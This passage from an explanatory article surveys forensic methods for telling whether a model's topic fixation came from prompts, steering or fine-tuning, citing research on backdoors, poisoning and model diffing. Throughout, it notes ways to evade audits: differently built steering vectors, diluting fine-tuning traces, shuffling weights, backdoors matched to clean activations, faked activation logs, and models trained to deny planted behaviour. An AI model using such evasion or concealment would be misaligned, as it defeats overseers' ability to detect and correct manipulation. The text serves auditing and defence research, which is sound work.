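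Detection rose sharply with strength, as the formula predicts. Gemma 2 9B detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

Detection depended just as much on the vector's direction. The researchers built new vectors by other methods, scaled them to the length of the training vectors and measured their cosine similarity to the training vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Gemma detected 64 to 96% of vectors from methods with a similarity of about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% from methods with a similarity below 0.3. The model had learned to recognise a family of directions, so an operator could evade detection by building the vector differently. The tests didn't include sparse autoencoder features, which Anthropic used for Golden Gate Claude.

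Text could mislead the trained model too. When the researchers injected one concept and filled the context with text about another, Gemma's accuracy fell to 70%. In one example, they injected "dog" after a passage about loving cats, and the model reported no anomalies. A system prompt about one subject might therefore help hide steering towards another.

The training lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Slightly weakening the fine-tuning restored some of the lost performance without reducing detection. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

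Detecting steering did not help models resist it either. When the researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because untrained models often produced gibberish under strong steering, while trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Detection training also weakened safety training. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%.

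A developer might accept some of these drawbacks to catch tampering by others. An operator who secretly steers its own model has no reason to, and an outsider can't add the training to someone else's service.

### Self-description after fine-tuning

Models can be surprisingly good at describing what fine-tuning has taught them. Lederman and Mahowald recount that, in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as taking risks, using data that demonstrated the behaviour but never described it. The models could describe these tendencies when asked.

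The most carefully controlled example that Singh and colleagues discuss is a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between two condos or two refrigerators. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the training data showed the person's choices but not the weights. When the models were asked in a separate conversation how heavily they had weighted each attribute, their answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training showed almost no correlation, at 0.10 and −0.01.

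A model trained to mention bridges might therefore admit to the habit in a fresh conversation, before it had mentioned one. That would be more informative than Golden Gate Claude's late concession, because the model couldn't have inferred the habit from its earlier output. But the admission wouldn't show where the habit came from, because models can also describe unintended effects of their training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful as a side effect, and then on data that reverses it. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than after the second. If OpenAI's models had admitted to a fondness for goblins, the admission would therefore have been consistent with either an accident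 or sabotage.

The model's self-description might not even have been evidence of training. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small fine-tuning change could produce accurate self-description and that a single steering vector reproduced nearly all of its effect. Steering an unaltered model with that vector would presumably produce much the same self-description.

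Bozoukov and colleagues found that self-description was limited to particular domains, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that models' descriptions of themselves are generic. In that study, fine-tuning made models much better at predicting how readily they would agree with statements, but it also changed how readily they agreed. An investigator who trains a suspect model to describe itself may therefore get an accurate description of the slightly changed model rather than of the original.

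Poisoned models are particularly bad at naming their own triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* reports that models with ordinary fine-tuning scored at most 0.008 on this task, where 1 is a perfect answer. After reinforcement learning taught them to propose triggers that set off the planted behaviour, the scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00 across five types of backdoor. During this training, a model with a backdoor for insecure code also found many natural phrases that weren't the planted trigger but still made it write vulnerable code.

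### What a confession, a denial or silence is worth

A model's report that it was manipulated is most useful when it includes something an investigator can test. The investigator can run a recited prompt on a copy of the model, or insert a named trigger and count how often the fixation appears. A recited prompt that reproduces the fixation is a plausible cause even if its wording is inexact. A claim to have noticed an injected thought can't be tested from outside, and for a model like Gemma it may even suggest the wrong method of manipulation. The investigator should also put the same leading questions to the reference model, to find out how often an unaltered model produces such reports.

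A model's denial is very weak evidence that it wasn't manipulated. Suppose a steered model reports the steering 20% of the time, as Opus 4.1 did under the best conditions, and an unsteered one never does. If the probability of steering was 50% beforehand, a denial lowers it only to 44%. With the plain question that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen, the probability would hardly change. A denial of hidden instructions is also weak evidence, because an operator can tell the model to keep them private. A denial doesn't rule out training either, because whoever planted the behaviour may also have trained the model not to admit it, as happened with every model in AuditBench.

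An investigator should expect a model to keep returning to a subject without remarking on it, whether the model was prompted, steered or fine-tuned. Restarts are rare even under steering. Remarks like Grok's "I'm instructed to accept as real" may be more common when there is an instruction to refer to. If so, thousands of answers without such a remark would be slight evidence against a prompt. It is unclear how slight, because nobody seems to have compared how often prompted, steered and fine-tuned models make these remarks without being asked.

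## Measurements inside the model

An investigator with white-box access can examine what a model computes instead of asking it. The simplest test is to run a copy of the weights without the operator's system prompt or steering code. If the model still brings up bridges when asked about tax, the weights are enough to produce the fixation. If it stops, the operator's software was contributing, although a trained habit that needs a particular prompt would stop too.

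This test misses a fixation that appears only with an unknown trigger, and it doesn't show what the model learned in training. Researchers approach both problems with model diffing, which compares a suspect model with the model it was trained from.

### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can shift a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to build the Activation Difference Lens:

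1. Run the suspect model and the reference model on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts.
2. Record the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the five positions.
3. Subtract the reference's activations from the suspect's and average over the texts.
4. Convert each average into words, for example by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it is given.
5. Steer the suspect model with the average while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates what it learned in training.

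For position $j$ and $N$ texts $x_i$, the average is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{reference}}(x_i)\right)$$

Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out, which leaves whatever the training added everywhere.

One of the tested models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, much like the owl-preferring student described earlier. The lens returned the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model produced the phrase "cozy cat coffee".

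The tests covered 33 model organisms, most of which had learned false facts from invented documents. An automated investigator could send a limited number of prompts to both the suspect model and the reference model, and had to describe what the suspect was trained for. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5.

| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
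|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The investigator therefore learned more by using the lens without asking any questions than by asking 50 questions without the lens. The lens was less useful for models that had learned a word-guessing game, because their replies openly described the game to the chat-only investigator.

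Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake baking all the time. To test this, they replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along the direction $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal had been interfering with those predictions.

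The explanation also suggests how to hide the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the automated investigators no longer averaged above 2. But the added text also made models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. The broad training used to turn a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no trace.

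This seriously limits the lens's usefulness for investigating a fixation in a commercial model. The Tesla attack described earlier poisoned only 3% of the data, and the goblin habit came from a large and varied training run. Minder and colleagues didn't test either case, but both look more like the mixed data on which the lens failed than the narrow data on which it worked.

The investigator also can't use the lens to distinguish training from steering if the activations come from the live service. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activations for every text, so the average difference at the steered layer is $\alpha v$, which the lens would convert into words about bridges. The investigator has to run the weights outside the live service or compare them directly with the reference.

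### A backdoor about whales

Most model organisms for diffing don't have topic fixations, but Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built one that does. They trained a small Qwen model to work a fact or comparison about whales into its answer when the prompt contained the string «DEPLOY-7», and to answer normally otherwise. It mentioned whales in 94% of answers with the trigger and 0% without. A second version brought up whales in 79% of answers about classical music.

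They compared several diffing methods on these models. One, called Diff Mining, looks only at output scores. It finds the 100 tokens whose scores the suspect raises most at each position of some ordinary texts, then counts how often each token appears among them. Another subtracts the weights:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

If the layer's internal activity is $m$, the change adds $\sigma_i (v_i^{\top} m)\,u_i$ to the residual stream for each $i$. Here $v_i$ is a pattern the layer has learned to respond to, $u_i$ is the direction it adds in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. If $\sigma_i = 2$, a question about tax that doesn't match the pattern ($v_i^{\top} m = 0$) adds nothing, and a trigger that matches it strongly ($v_i^{\top} m = 3$) adds $6u_i$. An investigator can convert $u_i$ into words without running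 the model on any trigger.

The conversion is better if it accounts for how later layers change the direction. The J++-lens estimates this change with one matrix per layer. The table shows the best rank that any of five whale-related words reached in each method's combined list of 72,558 tokens. The last column shows results for a model that the researchers also penalised during training for giving those words a probability above one in a million when the trigger was absent.

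| Method | What it compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trace trained away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, simple conversion | Activations | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activation Difference Lens with J++-lens | Activations | 2 | 368 |
| Diff Mining | Output scores | 1 | Over 8,500 |
| Weight difference, simple conversion | Weights | 28 | 17 |
| Weight difference with J++-lens | Weights | 1 | 1 |

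Diff Mining ranked first even though the model never mentioned whales in the trigger-free tests. Training had made whale words slightly more likely everywhere. The increase was too small to show up in the answers but large enough to show up in the scores. After the researchers trained this increase away, only the weight differences still pointed clearly to whales.

An attacker can also evade detection by weight differences. Shuffling a layer's internal units leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes its weights look different everywhere. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream, and not those that write to it, also hides the backdoor. Neither trick works against the activation lens or Diff Mining. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that resisted both kinds of evasion, so an investigator should use at least two methods.

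Their ranking requires knowing the target word in advance, and they point out that an auditor normally doesn't know it. Someone investigating a fixation already knows the word, because the fixation prompted the investigation, and can look up "bridge" in the list directly.

A word's high rank still needs to be compared with its rank in a control model. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. No method ranked a whale word highly in the controls for the whale backdoors. But for another backdoor, which made the model stop refusing harmful requests, several methods also found refusal words in the control. An investigator who finds "bridge" near the top should therefore check where it ranks after one of the company's ordinary updates. Even a clear result would show only that training strengthened the subject, because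 an accidental fixation could produce the same list.

### Finding the prompts that set a behaviour off

An investigator who suspects a trigger also wants to know which prompts to test. Haselhorst and colleagues look for prompts that cause unusual computation in a model, regardless of its output. Their method, activation-matched finetuning, trains a public model that they assume to be clean to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal computation but not its hidden behaviour. If the two models' activations differ on a later prompt, the suspect is computing something the ordinary prompts didn't reveal.

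A user triggers their Harry Potter backdoor, the one that quotes Voldemort, by talking obsessively about the series. The z-scores below measure the gap between the two models at the last token of the prompt, before the suspect model has written anything. Each score is the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

| Prompts | z-score |
|---|---|
| The trigger: obsession with Harry Potter | 204.26 |
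| Harry Potter as a subject, without the obsession | 6.06 |
| Near-misses made in the same way as the training data | 3.69 |
| Obsession with a fictional franchise | 2.74 |

The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects, and the groups closest to the trigger stood out, so they didn't need to guess the trigger exactly. A few groups were designed to be close to a trigger, which makes the test somewhat easier than a search through real conversations. However, the scores fall off steeply. A threshold that admits the top 5% would flag about 26 groups, so an investigator would have to check some false positives.

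Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could evade the method by training the backdoor to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that evasion sacrifices the backdoor, but one that works half the time might be enough for someone who wants to spread a slogan. Without the countermeasure, the backdoor always fired on its trigger and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With one mild version of the countermeasure, the backdoor fired 48% of the time and the group fell to 31st.

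The method cannot detect a fixation that is always present. If the suspect mentions goblins in answers to ordinary prompts, the copy learns the same computation and the gap disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues accept this limit because they designed the method for behaviours with a narrow trigger. For the same reason, the method would presumably miss a steering vector that is on for every prompt.

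A large gap doesn't establish intent either. A version of Qwen2.5 stood out on politically sensitive questions about China, with a z-score of 5.01. The researchers could tie this to the model's later training but not to a deliberate decision to censor the model.

### Features that detect and features that control

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to explaining a fixation because an investigator can look for a feature about the subject and see when it is active, though a feature can be active without causing anything. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

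They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's residual stream and on the outputs of its attention units and MLPs. To find features that detect the trigger, they compared prompts containing it with ordinary text and with plain requests for a translation. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then tested whether the features control the model's behavior by removing features from triggered prompts and by boosting a feature on prompts without the trigger.

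In the eight-billion-parameter model, one attention feature detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.0. Boosting it made the model switch to French only 1% of the time, and removing the detecting features in that autoencoder didn't stop the trigger from working. A residual-stream feature at the same layer had an F1 of 0.9989. In the residual-stream autoencoder, boosting one feature produced French on 89% of prompts without a trigger, and removing the selected features reduced French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

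Removing a behaviour could also be easier than producing it. At the same layer, removing residual-stream features cut German on triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but boosting such features produced no German. The researchers suggest that the model had seen too little German in training for boosting one feature to produce it.

Features near the end of the model mostly reflected an output language that earlier layers had already determined. The top French feature in the last layer fired on French text in general, and boosting it had almost no effect. When the candidate features there were removed, the rate of French output on triggered prompts rose from 71% to 77%.

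Any model that is writing about bridges will probably have a bridge feature active, whether the cause is a prompt, steering or training. The feature could be active without contributing to the fixation, so to show that it contributes, an investigator has to remove it and count the mentions of bridges again. Even then, the result doesn't show how the fixation was produced, since a system prompt and altered weights could both work through the same feature.

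Antoun and colleagues also tried to simulate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, by training autoencoders on text that didn't contain it. Boosting features from these autoencoders still switched the model to French 91% of the time and to German 93%. But at that layer, the autoencoders distorted the activations so much that the trigger largely stopped working, so the researchers could not tell whether the features belonged to the backdoor or were ones the model ordinarily uses to write French and German.

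### Could a prompt produce a steered state?

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so comparing weights can't reveal it, but examining activations might. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that, with probability 1, no prompt would put the unsteered model into exactly the same internal state as steering does.

Prompts can be listed one by one, while the residual stream can take a continuous range of values. The states that prompts can reach are isolated points in that range. A random push away from one point has no chance of landing exactly on another, just as adding a random decimal to a whole number almost never gives a whole number.

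But engineers don't choose steering vectors at random. They usually calculate them from the model's own activations, which might make a match more likely. The proof deals with this by asking for which weights a match could occur. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, one prompt produces the state $2w$, another produces $3w$, and the steering vector works out as $w^2$. The steered first state equals the second only if

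$$2w + w^2 = 3w$$

which means that $w$ is 0 or 1. A weight that started at a random value and then went through ordinary training will almost surely be neither.

A real model has billions of weights, but the argument is similar. The distance between a steered state and a prompt's state is a smooth function of the weights, of the kind called real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights miss it. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights for which the states differ, and the researchers construct one for each case. If a vector is designed to match another prompt's state at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

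The experiments used three small models, with vectors that either switched off refusals or made the model act evil. For each vector, the researchers tried to reconstruct the text of ten prompts from their activations. An algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activations matched, and moved on to the next position.

This recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. When the researchers instead accepted the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally. The steered state was therefore close to the same prompt's unsteered state, not to that of another prompt that asks for evil behaviour.

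They also tried to bring the model closer to the steered state by putting up to 64 examples of harmful answers before the question. With enough examples, the small Llama model stopped refusing, as the steered model had, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. In another test, it copied a steered answer word for word, and its activations still differed from the steered ones.

The proof has weaknesses for an investigator. It establishes that the match is never exact, but not how large the mismatch is. States of 1 and 1.0000001 don't match, yet no one could tell the resulting answers apart. The proof also assumes continuous values, so it doesn't strictly apply to the rounded numbers that computers store. The researchers obtained similar results with a model whose weights they had heavily rounded, but they leave open whether some prompt could come very close to a steered state.

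Zhu and Zhu proved a match between steering and prompting in a single attention head, which gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. The match holds for a family of later states, and outside that family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. What later tokens receive from the steered token's state may look quite normal without contradicting the proof that no prompt produces the state itself.

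The bigger problem is that the method needs the exact weights. If an investigator uses last month's weights to check activations from this month's model, hardly any state will match a prompt, even if nobody steered anything. A mismatch would then point to routine training as much as to steering, so the investigator must first establish which weights were running.

An investigator who has the full context also needs to check only the prompt the model received, rather than search through all possible prompts.

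### Working through a case

Suppose a company's assistant mentions bridges in 26% of unrelated answers, and the company gives an investigator full access. The company has saved the activations from some of these answers. The investigator could proceed in this order:

1. Compare the weights the service was using with a trusted copy, such as an archived release from before the fixation began.
2. Recover everything the model received as input, including the system prompt, earlier messages, retrieved documents and the hidden tokens that mark whose turn it is.
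3. Run the trusted weights on that input followed by the answer the service actually gave, so that the rerun contains the same tokens as the original.
4. Subtract the recomputed activations from the logged ones at every saved layer and token.

Let $c$ be the complete sequence of tokens, $\theta_0$ the trusted weights, and $H_\ell(\theta_0, c)$ the states that layer $\ell$ should produce. If $L_\ell$ are the logged states, the difference is

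$$D_\ell = L_\ell - H_\ell(\theta_0, c)$$

What remains after the subtraction follows from how each route works.

**A prompt edit produces no activation difference.** The edited prompt is part of $c$, and the same weights produce the same states from the same tokens, so $D_\ell = 0$ at every layer. If the investigator mistakenly uses the old prompt, the activations will differ by an amount that varies from token to token. A zero difference means that the weights and the recovered input fully account for the activations, but the prompt may still be harmful, so the investigator should read it next.

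**Steering leaves a constant difference at the steered layer.** Suppose the operator adds $\alpha v$ after layer 15 at every token. Up to that point, the layers process the same tokens in the same way as in the rerun, so the logged and recomputed states match. Once the vector is added, they differ by $\alpha v$ at every token. For example, if the logged states for three tokens are (4, 7), (6, 2) and (3, 5), and the recomputed ones are (1, 7), (3, 2) and (0, 5), the difference is (3, 0) each time. Later layers transform the altered states, so the difference then varies from token to token.

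If the operator steers at several layers, the subtraction isolates the added vector only at the first, because each later steered layer receives states that were already altered. For a later layer, the investigator can feed the logged states from just before it into the trusted weights, compute only that layer, and subtract the result from the logged output. The difference is again the added vector.

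Some steering changes the activations by an amount that varies between tokens. Anthropic's clamping of the bridge feature, for example, would leave a difference of $(c_0 - f(x))\,d$, where $c_0$ is the chosen value and $f(x)$ is how active the feature already was. The direction $d$ is the same at every token, but the size varies with $f(x)$. Differences that all lie along one line therefore also suggest steering, even if their lengths vary.

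**Training leaves differences that vary with the input.** If fine-tuning has changed a matrix by $\Delta W$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W m$, which depends on the layer's internal activity $m$. Suppose $\Delta W$ halves the first number in $m$ and sets the second to 0. Then an activity of (2, 1) gives a difference of (1, 0), and an activity of (6, 1) gives (3, 0). With many changed matrices, the difference will usually vary in direction as well as size.

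Fine-tuning can sometimes act almost like a constant vector added to the activations, so the investigator compares the weights first. If the served weights are identical to the trusted copy, training can't have caused a constant difference. If they aren't, the investigator can repeat the rerun with the served weights. If the difference disappears, the new weights explain it, and nothing else was acting on the activations.

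| What the operator did | Do the weights match? | Before the steered layer | At the steered layer | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the prompt, which the rerun includes | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Added a constant vector | Yes | Nothing | The same vector at each steered token | Varies |
| Trained the model, rerun with the trusted copy | No | Usually varies | Usually varies | Varies |
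| Trained the model, rerun with the served weights | No | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The first and last rows differ only in the comparison of the weights. A rule that adjusts the scores just before the model chooses a token would also leave no difference in the activations, so the investigator needs the final scores too.

These results show what the operator changed, but the change may have nothing to do with bridges. It might be meant to make the assistant more polite. To test whether a change causes the fixation, the investigator can remove one change at a time and send the same unrelated prompts again. If removing the steering vector lowers the mention rate from 26% to 0.2%, the fixation depended on the vector. If the rate falls only to 20%, something else causes most of the mentions.

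### What the company must have recorded

The derivation assumes that the same calculation always gives the same result, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total becomes 1,010. *LLM-42* (2026) identifies this effect of rounding as the source of varying results in the systems that run language models. The order of additions can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing.

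*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. This is a good reason to feed the logged answer into the rerun instead of letting the model write a new one, which might diverge after a few words.

*Vosti* (2026) defines a deterministic system as one in which the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always give scores identical to the last bit. A company that used such a system from the start could expect a difference of exactly zero after a prompt edit. Otherwise, the investigator must know how much difference is normal. Karvonen and colleagues measure this by running the correct model on different hardware and software, then flag only results outside the range they observed. For one of their models, switching software alone caused differences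 about as large as deliberately reducing precision did.

Even with some noise, a rerun should make steering much easier to detect than it is from the activations alone. Subtracting the recomputed state removes the variation between prompts, which the formula from *Steering Awareness* counts as noise, so the only noise left is rounding differences. A push of 0.5 is nearly invisible when activations vary by 6 between prompts, but it would be obvious if two runs of the same prompt differed by only 0.01.

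Saving the activations of a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer takes about 262 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or 131 megabytes for a 500-token answer. Karvonen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by multiplying each activation vector by a random matrix $P$, which produces a much shorter fingerprint. They could detect almost perfectly that a service had stored its weights at four-bit precision using the fingerprints of two tokens.

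Their tests covered reduced precision, wrong settings and simulated bugs, not steering. But the fingerprint of a steered state should still be useful, because

$$P(h + \alpha v) - Ph = \alpha Pv$$

A constant vector therefore also leaves a constant difference in the fingerprints. The company would have to save the fingerprints at or near the steered layer, because a fingerprint from the last layer would show that something had changed but wouldn't reveal the constant vector.

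For the whole investigation, the company needs to have kept:

- the exact weights that were running, and an earlier copy that the investigator trusts
- every input token, including text the user never saw
- the answer, the final scores, the sampling settings and the random seed
- activations or fingerprints from several layers
- the numerical precision, software version and type of hardware

Few of these measurements help if the operator is willing to fake them. An operator could produce an answer with steering, then run the unsteered model over the finished text and save those activations instead, which would match the investigator's rerun perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues warn that activation fingerprints show only that a model could have processed a text, not that it wrote it.

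The random seed provides a partial check. Many systems choose each token by adding a random number, determined by the seed, to every score and taking the highest total. For example, if the unsteered model scores "road" at 4.0 and "bridge" at 1.0, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, the totals are 4.2 and 1.9, and the next token should be "road". If it is "bridge" instead, rounding is unlikely to explain the gap of 2.3. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, so a steered answer with faked activations would probably contain too many mismatches. The check would not identify steering as the cause, and it works only if the operator couldn't pick the seed after seeing the answer.
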